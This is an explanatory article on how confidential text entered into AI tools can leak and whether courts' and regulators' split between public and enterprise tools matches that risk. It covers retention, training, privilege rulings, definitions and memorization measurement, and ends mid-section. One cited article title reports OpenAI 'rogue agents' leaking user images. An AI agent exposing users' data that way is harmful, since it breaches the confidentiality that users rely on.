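# Public and enterprise AI tools: does the distinction track the real risk of leaking confidential inputs?

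## What happens to text given to an AI system

Generative AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produce text in reply to an input, which is whatever a user types or uploads and any files the system fetches for them. Because many inputs are confidential, courts, bar regulators and data protection authorities have sorted AI systems into two groups. They prohibit putting confidential text into public tools, which anyone can use on standard terms, but allow it in enterprise tools, which a provider supplies to an organization on business or negotiated terms. Regulators also call the two groups "open" and "closed".

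The Upper Tribunal drew this distinction in a 2026 British immigration case, *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, which lawyers usually call *Munir* after one of the applicants. An adviser told the judges that he had pasted emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve the wording and uploaded government decision letters to get summaries. The judges wrote that this places the information "on the internet in the public domain", breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege. They recommended closed tools "such as Microsoft Copilot" for the same work. In that passage, they did not identify anyone who had read the letters. Whether the distinction matches the real risk depends on the leak paths, the routes by which an input can reach someone not meant to see it.

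### The path of a merger letter

Suppose a solicitor has written to a listed company about a merger it has not yet announced. She uploads the letter to a chatbot and asks for a one-page summary. Anyone who learns the contents before the announcement could trade on them.

The first copies are on her own device, as the original file and later the summary she saves. Text can pass from there to an AI system without the user noticing. The adviser in *Munir* was not certain how a nonexistent case had got into his grounds of appeal, but his best guess was that he had accidentally clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search.

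Her browser encrypts the letter before sending it, so the operator of the office Wi-Fi or the internet line cannot read it. The provider's front end, the servers that receive requests and pass them on, must decrypt the letter before the provider can process it. Another company may do this for the provider. OpenAI, for example, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to the American and European regional addresses of its API.

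Software then assembles the full input by combining the letter and the question with the provider's standing instructions, earlier messages in the conversation and sometimes material from other files. Many services also run a filter at this point. Microsoft's Azure cloud service for running AI models checks both inputs and answers for harmful content as they pass through.

The text then goes to the servers that run the model. They break it into tokens, fragments about the size of a short word, and turn each token into a list of numbers. The model calculates with those numbers to produce the answer one token at a time. OpenAI may keep some intermediate results on the machine as encrypted arrays for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating the calculation if the same text comes in again.

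Although the model converts text into numbers, the product around it usually keeps the letter and the summary in plain words as chat history. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, stores each exchange in a history that the user can view and delete, as Microsoft explains in its description of the product's architecture. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, a guide for barristers, Fields concludes from the conversion into numbers that the original text "is not what sits in the system". That is a fair description of the calculation inside the model, but it is wrong about the product as a whole.

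A further copy may go into safety logs, which providers keep to detect misuse. OpenAI creates these logs by default for its programming interface and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. When Microsoft's Azure service detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's inputs for review, first by software and then, if necessary, by authorized employees. The Illinois ARDC, which disciplines lawyers in the state, warns that AI tools hold data in several layers, each of which may have its own retention period. Deleting the conversation on screen therefore affects only one of the copies.

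Last, the letter may enter a training set, the text a provider uses to build a later model. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company first takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in the data. This protects the solicitor less than it would protect a patient, because the price of a takeover is not personal information.

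### Answering, remembering and training

Many people assume that a chatbot absorbs what it is told and may pass it on to the next person who asks. Answering a question does not work like that. A language model consists of a procedure and a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training has fixed. Write θ for the parameters and x for the input. To answer, the servers calculate

p(next token | x, θ),

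the probability of each possible next token. They pick one, add it to the end of x and repeat. The merger enters this calculation only through x, and no step in it alters θ. When another customer's question arrives, the servers begin again with the same θ and a different x. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as "stateless" for this reason.

Training is a separate calculation. A program measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, a quantity called the loss, L(θ, x), and then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it:

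θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ, x),

where η is a small step size and ∇L is the slope of the loss. The letter can leave a trace in the parameters only if somebody runs a calculation of this second kind on it, or on data derived from it. Whether the resulting model could then repeat the letter to a stranger is the problem of memorization, and it needs evidence of its own.

In March 2023, David C and Paul J, technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *ChatGPT and large language models* that a query does not become part of the model, but that the provider can see it, stores it and will almost certainly use it for development at some point. In some products, the delay between a query and its use in training has since become much shorter. Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its Composer model and uses their reactions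 as a training signal to adjust the model's parameters. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that this cycle can produce a new version as often as every five hours. The model still does not change while it answers a user, but the version that replaces it may have learned from that user's session by the end of the working day.

Chatbots can carry information from one conversation to the next, which is a large part of why people think they learn from inputs. But chat history, memory and training are separate mechanisms. Chat history is a stored record of past conversations. Memory is a set of notes, or a running summary, that the software uses when it assembles a later input, so it changes the input x. Training changes the model's parameters θ, which memory leaves unchanged.

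ChatGPT has a separate control for each of them. A user can keep the history and still refuse training, as OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains. Turning memory off does not delete past chats. Deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The solicitor could therefore erase her conversation about the letter and leave behind a note that she is working on the merger. To remove the information, she would have to delete the chat, the saved memory and any copy in her file library. A temporary chat stays out of the history, creates no memories and is not used for training, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

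### Who might end up with the letter

People tend to worry first about other users of the same service seeing the letter. That could happen if a later model had memorized it, or if a software fault or a badly shared link exposed the conversation.

A provider's own staff and contractors may be able to read the text. OpenAI allows authorized people to open consumer conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of training rules out only the last of these purposes.

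Outsiders may break in and copy stored conversations. Courts, police and opponents in a lawsuit may demand them. An August Washington Post article, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), described a growing number of Americans whose private chatbot conversations had come out in court. David C and Paul J point out that a company with a different attitude to privacy may later buy the provider. They add that even who asked a question, and when, can be revealing. If a known takeover lawyer suddenly asks about one small company, an observer could guess that a bid is planned without seeing any confidential document.

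Confidential text can also reach colleagues who have no right to see it. A large law firm may have one team advising the buyer and another that must know nothing about the deal. An AI assistant that searches the firm's files makes a letter saved in the wrong place much easier to find. Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieves only what the user already has permission to open, which protects the letter if the firm set those permissions correctly.

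### A leak and a loss of legal confidentiality

Legal privilege is a client's right to withhold from courts and opponents confidential communications between client and lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. Waiver is the loss of that right through the client's own conduct, typically by voluntarily giving the communication to a third party who will not keep it confidential. *Lessons from United States v. Heppner*, by the American firm McDermott, states the US rule in nearly those terms. The English firm Birketts says that privilege may be lost when someone shares advice in circumstances where it is "no longer controlled or protected".

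So an upload raises a question of fact, whether the information has reached anyone, and a question of law, whether a court would still regard it as confidential. The answers can differ in either direction. If a thief copies the merger letter from a well-protected server, an outsider has the information, but the client has probably waived nothing, because the law "has never treated vulnerability to theft as waiver", as Fields puts it. In *Munir*, by contrast, the judges declared confidentiality lost because of the upload alone. If the solicitor deletes the conversation promptly, fewer people could read it, but in Fields's view deletion can't undo a waiver that has already happened.

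*United States v. Heppner*, which a federal judge in New York decided in February 2026, shows that a court may consider an AI provider's privacy policy when assessing whether documents were confidential, even if prosecutors did not get them from the provider. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out defense arguments and later gave the results to his lawyers. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) recounts that FBI agents seized the documents when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff assessed their confidentiality partly by Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to collect inputs, train on them and disclose them to government authorities.

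Curl and Kshirsagar accept the result, because Claude is not a lawyer and no lawyer had told Heppner to use it. They object to the reasoning about the privacy policy, because ordinary email and cloud storage services have similar terms, and courts do not usually hold that a client gives up privilege by storing a document there. They also note that it is still an open question whether a model's memorization of a document counts as disclosure. Their objection has merit, since a test based only on the terms would also cover a great deal of ordinary office software. Part of the ruling, however, did not depend on the type of tool. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* reports that Rakoff quoted scholarship holding that privilege needs "a trusting human relationship" with a licensed professional, which an enterprise chatbot cannot offer either.

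Fields defends a version of the test based on contract terms. He points out that nobody in *Munir* argued the confidentiality point or gave evidence about the technology, and that Copilot also sends the document to computers outside the firm. In his view, the document is protected by a contract that forbids the provider to show it to a person. Asking whether such a contract exists is better than asking whether a tool is "open", but an enterprise product can fail this test too. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, lets employees read flagged inputs unless Microsoft has approved the customer for an exemption.

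### Three meanings of "open"

Some of the confusion comes from the term "open source". The Upper Tribunal called ChatGPT an "open-source AI tool", but in software the term means that the developer publishes the code for others to inspect and reuse, which is not true of ChatGPT. The Law Gazette takes the judges to mean open to anyone, and contrasts the freely accessible version of ChatGPT with private installations of Copilot. The law firm Slaughter and May also uses the term, but explains it as covering tools that store users' inputs and train on them, which is different from being open to anyone.

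AI developers use "open" mostly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The term doesn't indicate who receives the inputs. Cursor built a recent version of its Composer model on the open weights of Kimi, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and sells it as a commercial service. Firms that use Composer send their text to Cursor, while a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own premises sends its text to nobody. When a cloud company hosts a model that someone else made, confidentiality depends on how the host handles the inputs. Microsoft commits not to pass inputs to the makers of the models it hosts in this way.

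"Open" can also mean connected to the internet. A chatbot that searches the web sends out queries that may include part of the input. ChatGPT can also use remembered details to refine a search. An enterprise tool with web search turned on is open in this sense, while a free open-weight model on a laptop with no network connection is closed.

### Six setups

The labels "public" and "enterprise" are too coarse to describe the many paths text can take, so this section uses six setups that cover the common ways of using AI at work, from a free chatbot to a model on the organization's own machine.

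| Setup | What the solicitor uses | Example | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A free chatbot on default settings | ChatGPT Free | OpenAI |
| B | The same chatbot with training switched off | ChatGPT Free, opted out | OpenAI |
| C | A small-team business plan | ChatGPT Business | OpenAI |
| D | An enterprise assistant connected to company files | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft |
| E | Programmatic access with zero data retention | OpenAI's API | OpenAI |
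| F | An open-weight model on the organization's own server | A downloaded model | The organization |

A and B are the same product with one setting changed. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out. If the solicitor uploads the letter on Monday and opts out on Tuesday, the promise does not cover that upload.

Under setup C, OpenAI does not train on inputs by default. The plan was called ChatGPT Team until August 2025, and older guidance still uses that name. The company workspace is not fully separate from personal accounts. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* confirms that when someone merges a personal account into the workspace, the memories merge too.

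In setup D, Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents the user has permission to open, and adds what seems relevant to the input before the model answers. The merger letter can therefore become part of an input even if nobody uploaded it. Microsoft has also offered a consumer app called Copilot, and told its users not to enter confidential information they would not want Microsoft to use. The Upper Tribunal's recommendation of "Microsoft Copilot" does not distinguish between the two products.

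In Setup E, a program, perhaps one that a legal technology company has written, sends the letter to the model through an application programming interface (API), rather than a person typing into a chat window. Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store inputs and outputs after answering, with listed exceptions. OpenAI grants this only to customers it has approved. Even under such an agreement, some functions, such as file storage, keep what the customer puts in them, and anything the program passes to another company's tool falls under that company's rules.

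With setup F, no outside provider receives the letter. David C and Paul J thought in 2023 that such a system might be suitable for an organization's own data once it had passed a security assessment. The front end, logs and stored conversations still exist, but they belong to the organization, and only its administrators and anyone who gets into its network can read them.

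## How courts and regulators divide AI tools into open and closed

Most of the rules that lawyers, judges and civil servants have to follow divide AI tools into two categories rather than six setups, and the bodies that wrote them draw the boundary in different places. Some look at whether the provider trains on inputs, others at who controls the system or who can open an account. The choice of test makes no difference for a free chatbot on default settings, but it can determine whether the solicitor may upload her merger letter using a business subscription or a cloud service with a no-training contract.

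### Rules about tools that learn

In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organization, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. Its ethics committee was mainly concerned with "self-learning" tools, which use inputs to improve later answers. The committee concluded that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting information about the client's case into such a tool, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

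The committee feared that a tool might absorb information about one client and repeat it to a lawyer working for another. The second lawyer might then put it in a court filing without recognizing it as confidential. This could happen even if only one firm used the tool, so the committee's test does not depend on whether the public can use it.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) gives judges in England and Wales a similar explanation, but states it as fact about all current public chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Meta AI. It warns that these chatbots "remember every question that you ask them" and can then use what they remember to answer other users. Judges must enter only information that is already public, and should regard any input as "published to all the world".

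The judiciary's claim that a chatbot remembers every question confuses chat history with training. It is also hard to reconcile with the judiciary's advice to switch off chat history where possible, because this should prevent training and lead to permanent deletion after 30 days. If that is right, the chatbot does not remember every question. ChatGPT now has separate controls for history and training, so the advice describes a temporary chat better than the ordinary settings. The judiciary still tells judges to assume that anything they enter is disclosed, even with history off.

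The New York State Unified Court System also attributes the danger to training. According to its interim policy for judges and staff, announced in *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), ChatGPT and many other public platforms have an "open training model", meaning that the provider collects inputs as training material and the model can reproduce them for anyone. Under the policy, staff should assume that anything they enter "will immediately become public". The explanation doesn't support "immediately", because training happens after the model answers, and even Cursor's unusually fast training cycle takes hours.

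### Rules about who controls the tool

New York's court system (UCS) permits the use of private models, which it defines as those that are "under UCS control" and do not share data with any public language model. Its appendix of approved products lists three: Microsoft's Azure AI services, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and the full Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was not yet available to staff. Staff may use these only in the court system's own tenant, its separately administered part of Microsoft's cloud. Since Microsoft owns the machines, "control" must mean something closer to managing the account.

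The public list includes the free version of ChatGPT, which staff may use for text that is not confidential. A note beneath it prohibits paid subscriptions. For ChatGPT Business, this ban is hard to justify as a way to protect inputs, since OpenAI may train on free accounts but does not train on Business accounts by default. Another rule in the policy suggests an administrative reason. Staff may not use court devices to reach any AI program that requires payment or a subscription unless the court system has provided it. A clerk who bought a subscription privately would create an account that the court system could not manage.

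The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, gives a more detailed definition in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024). A closed system processes data in a delimited and technically sealed environment, and only a specific, narrowly limited group of users has access. Those users control the inputs and outputs, and the provider is not meant to use either for further training. An open system is one that a provider runs, for example in the cloud, and that an indefinite group of people can reach over the internet.

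With an open system, the inputs leave the user's protected area, and the application may also use them to answer other people's questions, depending on how the provider has designed it. This qualification makes the German account more accurate than the English one, because it allows for a public chatbot that does not learn from its inputs. The authorities also point to two risks unrelated to learning. The provider may transfer personal data to a country not covered by European data protection law, and a tool with internet access may link a text to a named person or add to the information it contains about them. The authorities prefer closed systems but do not prohibit open ones.

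Officials outside the courts and data protection authorities use the same two categories. *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, the Australian Government's guidance for public servants and contractors, describes enterprise tools as "configured to meet agency data control and information security requirements" and warns that inputs to public tools may be shared with the provider. That warning doesn't separate the two categories very well, since the provider of an enterprise cloud service receives the inputs too. But the guidance is unusually careful about product names. It classes Microsoft 365 Copilot as an enterprise product and "Microsoft Copilot" as a public tool for individuals, and warns that public and enterprise tools can look alike.

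The Australian rule also depends on how sensitive the information is. Staff may put material marked OFFICIAL, the level for routine government business, into public tools if their agency agrees. They may not enter personal information or anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or higher. They must also assume that anything they enter could become public.

England and New York start from nearly the same assumption but set stricter rules. English judges may enter only information that is already public into a public AI tool. New York court staff may not enter even publicly filed court documents, because a judge may later seal the file or someone may have failed to redact a name. The court system reasons that an upload would make the exposure permanent.

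The Australian officials probably mean that staff should enter only what the agency could tolerate seeing published. They can't mean their assumption literally, since agencies do not put all their routine papers on the internet. One reason for this leniency, according to the companion guidance for agencies, *Managing access to public generative AI tools*, is that strict bans lead staff to use AI where the organization cannot see it.

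Australia also classifies AI tools by company. Under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's security rules, agencies have a list of certified hosting providers and must assess all others before allowing access. The list includes Google "(including Gemini and Notebook LM)" and Microsoft with all its products. Gemini is thus both an example of a public tool and a certified provider's product. The two classifications serve different purposes and do not contradict each other, but an official cannot tell from the product's name alone which information is allowed.

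### Doubts about closed tools

The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), issued by Chief Justice Debra Mortimer in April, relies much less on the distinction between open and closed tools. It begins by listing ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini alongside Microsoft Copilot and Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, without sorting them. The main text warns that information entered into a "generally accessible" tool may become available to other people, and that users may not know where the provider stores it or who will have access.

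Only footnote 7 compares the two kinds of tool. It says the risks of inadvertent disclosure "may be lower" in "closed" or "controlled" environments, and refers readers to a report by the Victorian Law Reform Commission. The court does not define "closed" or "controlled".

It also describes a problem that a closed environment does not solve. In litigation, each side may have to hand documents to the other, and the recipient may normally use them only for that case. The court warns that putting such documents into a "ringfenced or confidential" tool may breach this restriction if someone later uses the tool's output for a different purpose. Suppose a law firm receives a price list from its client's competitor in one lawsuit, and the firm's AI assistant draws on the list when a colleague advises another client. This breaks the rule even though the list has stayed inside the firm, and it can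 happen without any model being trained on the list.

The ABA's committee also worried about information passing between cases in one firm, but only through tools that learn. The Australian warning covers any tool whose output people can reuse. The court accepts that being certain that limits are effective may be "inconvenient or even quite difficult", and adds that this may influence the decision whether to use AI.

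### The remark about ChatGPT in *Munir*

The judges in *Munir* went further than any of these bodies. The Upper Tribunal decided two cases together, and the uploads the judges criticized came from the one that did not involve Fiza Munir. When the judges questioned Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser, about a nonexistent case cited in his grounds of appeal, he told them he now realized that putting client emails and Home Office decision letters into ChatGPT was a data breach. He said he would inform the clients and his regulators.

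After that admission, nobody at the hearing had much reason to dispute what happens to text in ChatGPT. In paragraph 21, which opens "We also observe", the judges made the remark about the public domain and recommended closed tools such as Copilot, which they said could do the summarizing "without these risks". They cited no technical evidence for either claim and did not discuss OpenAI's or Microsoft's terms. The American judge in *Heppner* had at least considered the provider's privacy policy.

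The judges asked Google's AI about the nonexistent case in several slightly different ways and concluded that this tool, too, is dangerous for legal research, because it named a different panel of Court of Appeal judges each time. They report no similar test of whether one ChatGPT user can retrieve what another has entered.

The remark is stricter in the judgment's general conclusions and headnote (the summary at the top) than in paragraph 21. In paragraph 21, a firm that had uploaded such documents "would... be advised to consult" the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator. In the conclusions and headnote, the conduct "should, in any event, be referred" to that office. Both omit the sentence about Copilot, so anyone who reads only the headnote learns of the prohibition but not the recommended alternative.

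The remark was obiter, meaning that the decision did not depend on it and it does not bind later courts. The judges made no referral in Mohammed's case because he had already reported himself. But the remark has been influential. *Dispute resolution*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes it as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on how putting privileged material into an AI tool affects privilege. Fields reports that both the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, have cited it.

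Sir Colin Birss, who heads the Chancery Division of the High Court, quoted the remark in an April 2026 speech, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI*. He said that, on the current approach, privilege would not seem to cover a person's exchanges with a public AI system because they do not appear to be confidential. He added that "there may be more to be said about the precise factual position", but that nobody can assume the exchanges remain confidential. He found it hard to see how a lawyer's use of a secure system to help advise a client could undermine privilege.

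Birss's version is easier to defend than the tribunal's. A lawyer who doesn't know what a provider will do with a letter can't assume that it will stay confidential. But that uncertainty doesn't mean the letter is in the public domain, and nothing in Mohammed's evidence showed that it was.

### Four claims that can be tested

Apart from their legal conclusions, these rules depend on four factual claims:

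1. A public tool learns from its users' inputs and can give them to other users.
2. Putting text into a public tool makes it available to the public.
3. Enterprise tools do not have these risks.
4. The category or name of a product shows which kind of tool it is.

The English judiciary and the New York courts rely on claim 1 for public tools in general. The ABA's committee applies it only to tools that learn, and the German authorities say it may be true, depending on the tool's design. The claim holds for the merger letter only if the provider selects the letter for training, the resulting model memorizes it, and another user enters a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. Researchers can test the last two steps by training a model on invented text that appears nowhere else and then trying to extract it.

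Claim 2 is stronger, because a model that occasionally repeated an input would still not make every input available to anyone who wanted it. The claim is false for an ordinary chatbot on the day of the upload, because answering the solicitor does not change the model that other customers use. A stranger could read her letter that day only through something else, such as a software fault or a shared link. The word "open" may have misled people. Anyone can use ChatGPT, just as anyone can open a webmail account, but an account does not let its holder read what other customers have written.

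Claim 2 is false, but how much that matters depends on how a court uses it. The English judiciary and the New York courts tell their staff to behave as if it were true. That is a reasonable precaution for someone deciding whether to upload a document, and causes them little more than inconvenience. The Upper Tribunal stated it as fact and concluded that the client's privilege had been lost. A client whose adviser has already uploaded a letter can no longer take precautions, and could lose a legal right because of a public disclosure that never happened.

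Of these bodies, only the Upper Tribunal asserts claim 3 outright. A single leak from an enterprise tool, by any path, would refute the claim that such tools are free of risk, but not the Australian court's statement that the risk "may be lower". By "these risks", the tribunal may have meant only publication and the resulting loss of confidentiality and privilege. That narrower claim is more plausible, but it gives a lawyer much less reassurance because it leaves out exposure to the provider's staff, hackers and colleagues who should not see the file.

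### One product, several categories

Claim 4 can be tested without an experiment, by comparing definitions. If a product's category shows what kind of tool it is, different definitions should put the same product in the same category. The table applies six definitions to the six setups. "Open" means that the tool counts as unsafe for confidential text under the rule, which for the ABA means that the tool is self-learning. "Unclear" means that the wording supports more than one answer. The table omits the Federal Court of Australia because it does not define a closed tool.

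| Source of the definition | A: free chatbot | B: training off | C: business plan | D: connected assistant | E: API, zero retention | F: own server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datenschutzkonferenz | Open | Open | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Closed |
| ABA | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | Open | Open | Unclear | Closed | Unclear | Closed |
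| New York State Unified Court System | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Unclear | Closed |
| Australian Government | Open | Open | Unclear | Closed | Unclear | Closed |
| Upper Tribunal | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Unclear | Unclear |

The free chatbot on default settings is the only tool that all six classify the same way. Switching off training changes a tool's category under the ABA's test, because the tool no longer learns from that user, but not under the rules that depend on who can open an account. In *Munir*, the judges named ChatGPT without mentioning its settings, and the table follows their wording.

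The business plan and the API are cloud services whose providers, by default or by contract, do not train on inputs. The German definition does not clearly classify them as open or closed. ChatGPT Business meets the condition about training and arguably the one about a limited group of users, since only members can enter a company's workspace. But the letter still leaves the firm for OpenAI's computers, and the Datenschutzkonferenz gives a cloud service as its example of an open system. Later in the same document, it describes an outside cloud provider as the customer's "extended arm", often working under a data processing contract. A data protection officer could therefore cite the document either to reject ChatGPT Business or to approve it.

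New York's court administrators sorted specific products into public and private lists, and the results are hard to predict from the definition. Copilot Chat is free but is on the private list. GitHub Copilot for Business or Enterprise, a programming assistant, requires a paid license and is hosted in the court system's own Microsoft tenant, but is on the public list. The policy gives the court system's own source code as an example of what must not go into a public tool, so, read literally, it allows the system's programmers to use GitHub Copilot but not to enter that code into it.

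The apparent agreement about the connected assistant depends on which product a person has in mind. In the table, this is Microsoft 365 Copilot. But the Upper Tribunal gave "Microsoft Copilot" as its example of a closed tool, and the Australian Government uses that name for a public one. A lawyer who followed the tribunal's wording and opened the consumer app would be using the kind of tool the judges meant to warn against. Birss was more precise in his speech, and said that English judges have "a secure form" of Copilot.

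An open-weight model on the firm's own server should be the easiest case, since no outside provider receives the text. Five of the definitions treat it as closed. But if its developer has also published the code, it fits the term "open-source AI tool" much better than ChatGPT does, and anyone reading *Munir* literally would have to keep confidential letters out of it.

Suppose the solicitor uploads the merger letter to ChatGPT Business. OpenAI's servers would process it in the same way whichever rules applied, but the rules lead to different results. Under the ABA's test, the special requirement of informed consent for self-learning tools would not apply. In the New York courts, an employee who bought the same subscription would be breaking the rules even without uploading anything. Under a literal reading of *Munir*'s headnote, the solicitor would have published the letter and should be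 referred to the Information Commissioner's Office.

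## Whether a model trained on user inputs can repeat them to others

The American Bar Association's committee feared that an AI tool might absorb one client's information and repeat it to a lawyer acting for someone else. For this to happen to the merger letter, the provider would have to put the conversation into a training set, and filtering would have to leave the letter in. The model would then have to memorize the letter, which means storing the text in its parameters so that it gives the text an unusually high probability. A stranger would also have to extract the passage, meaning get the model to output it, and realize that it was genuine.

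The chance of a leak by this path is therefore a product:

P(leak) = P(trained on) × P(memorized, if trained on) × P(extracted and recognized, if memorized)

If any one of these probabilities is zero, so is the result. Whether the provider trains on the letter depends mostly on the provider's terms and the user's settings. The other probabilities depend on the model and the text, and researchers have measured them mainly on books and web pages rather than private conversations.

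### Which conversations providers use for training

Personal ChatGPT accounts have a setting, "Improve the model for everyone", that allows training. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it is on by default in the free plan and in the paid Plus and Pro plans. Paying for a personal account therefore gives a solicitor no extra protection from training.

Anthropic used to leave consumer conversations out of training unless the user opted in. In August 2025 it reversed this with a new privacy policy, which allowed it to train on inputs and outputs unless users disabled the setting. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks revisions to online terms. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page for the Free, Pro and Max plans, instead describes training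 as something the user chooses to allow. Someone who has never opened the settings could draw opposite conclusions from the two accounts about whether Anthropic may train on their conversations.

When Anthropic announced the change, it also said it would not use deleted conversations for future training. That helps a user who notices the mistake quickly, but deletion can't remove a letter from a model already trained on it.

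Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and Meta AI also collect users' conversations to improve their responses, as James reports in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (2026). The relevant setting may be in an app other than a chatbot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that every software update seems to add AI features, and that people may not want companies to train on the work they do in those apps.

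For business customers, OpenAI and Anthropic both reverse the default:

| Service | Trains by default | What can still put a conversation into training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | After an opt-out: rating an answer, or using certain special-access programs |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu; OpenAI's API | No | The organization opts in to sharing |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, since 2025 | After an opt-out: rating an answer, a safety flag, or joining a testing program |
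| Claude for Work; Anthropic's API | No | Rating an answer, reporting a bug, or opting in |

The exception for rated responses is the easiest to trigger by accident. If the solicitor has opted out but clicks the thumbs-up under a summary, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including the letter. Anthropic's terms have a similar exception, and its page for commercial customers extends it to business accounts. The owner of an Anthropic Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the rating buttons for the whole organization, which would be a sensible precaution for a law firm.

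Anthropic may also use consumer conversations flagged for safety review, partly to train models for the team that enforces its usage rules. A stranger would have little chance of extracting those conversations from a detector that only this team uses. OpenAI's exception for special-access programs, such as Daybreak Blue, is more of a problem. These programs are for sensitive work, yet OpenAI may train on sessions from a personal account even when the user has turned training off. OpenAI says this strengthens its safeguards against cyber misuse, but a security consultant examining a client's weaknesses may get less protection than someone making an everyday request.

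One opt-out also doesn't cover everything. ChatGPT's voice mode has a separate opt-out, and so does the extra material that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, takes from a programmer's working environment. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to opt out separately in the browser they're using.

Business customers can also volunteer their data. OpenAI invites organizations that use its API to share feedback, test data, or inputs and outputs, and they can do so for a single project or the whole organization. A solicitor using a legal research product built on the API may have no way of knowing whether the product's developer shares data.

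The label is therefore a good guide to the default setting, but not to whether a particular conversation is used for training. Conversations from a free ChatGPT account with training turned off stay out of the training set, as do those from a business account on its default settings. The free account still counts as open under most of the regulators' definitions, whatever its settings.

### How training leaves a trace

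According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI deletes the account details attached to a conversation before training on it, then runs a filter for personal identifiers such as names and account numbers. Such a filter might catch the solicitor's name and telephone number in the merger letter, but probably not the offer price or the timetable.

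The text that remains affects the model through training. Language models are usually trained to reduce a loss of −ln q for each token, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The resulting correction for that token at the model's output has size 1 − q. A token the model expected with probability 0.99 produces a correction of 0.01, while one it gave a probability of 0.01 produces a correction of 0.99. The letter's polite opening is predictable, so it changes the model much less than the offer price does.

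A single correction is still small, and later training on other text may partly undo it. Models are more likely to memorize repeated text because each further copy pushes the parameters in much the same direction. Larger models also memorize more, probably because they have more room to store details without disturbing everything else. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured both effects in 2023. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, summarize the result as a consistent increase in extractable memorization with model capacity and with repetition in the training data.

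The risk is harder to assess for distinctive text. An unusual sentence produces larger corrections during training, but similar sentences elsewhere in the training data don't reinforce it. A standard confidentiality clause appears in so many documents that a model may reproduce it perfectly without ever having seen this letter, so its output reveals nothing. The model is much less likely to output the price, which would reveal a great deal.

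A model's design also affects how much it leaks. Most language models generate text from left to right, while diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. Luo and colleagues found that diffusion models leaked substantially less personal information than left-to-right models in matched tests. The diffusion models were more likely to reproduce training text word for word when they filled in fewer blanks at each step, because each word they restored correctly gave them more context for the next.

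### Measuring memorization with planted text

If a chatbot produces a sentence from a confidential letter, it may have memorized the letter, learned the same sentence from another source, or guessed the wording. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with a canary, an invented string that they add to the training data and that appears nowhere else. By varying the number of copies, they can also measure how much repetition it takes for a model to memorize the string.

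Suppose the canary is a sentence containing a random nine-digit reference number. After training, the researchers calculate the probability that the model gives to the same sentence with each of the billion possible numbers, and rank them from most to least probable. The exposure of the canary is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one).

With a billion candidates, the first term is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, its exposure is about 29.9 bits, and if it ranks thousandth, about 19.9. A number that had no effect on the model typically ranks near the middle of the list, with an exposure of about 1. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the list would need.

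This measure suits the merger letter better than a test of exact wording, since a trader only needs to know who is buying whom. If 256 listed companies could plausibly be the target and a model trained on the letter ranked the right one first, the exposure would be 8 bits. If the model ranked it thirty-second, the exposure would be only 3 bits, but the trader would still have narrowed 256 candidates to 32 without the model reproducing any of the letter's text.

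But he would have to know that the ranking came from the letter. The model might rank a company highly because journalists had been speculating about it for months. Canaries avoid this problem because, unlike real secrets, they contain random numbers.

### How many attempts extraction takes

A model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of a whole passage z is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

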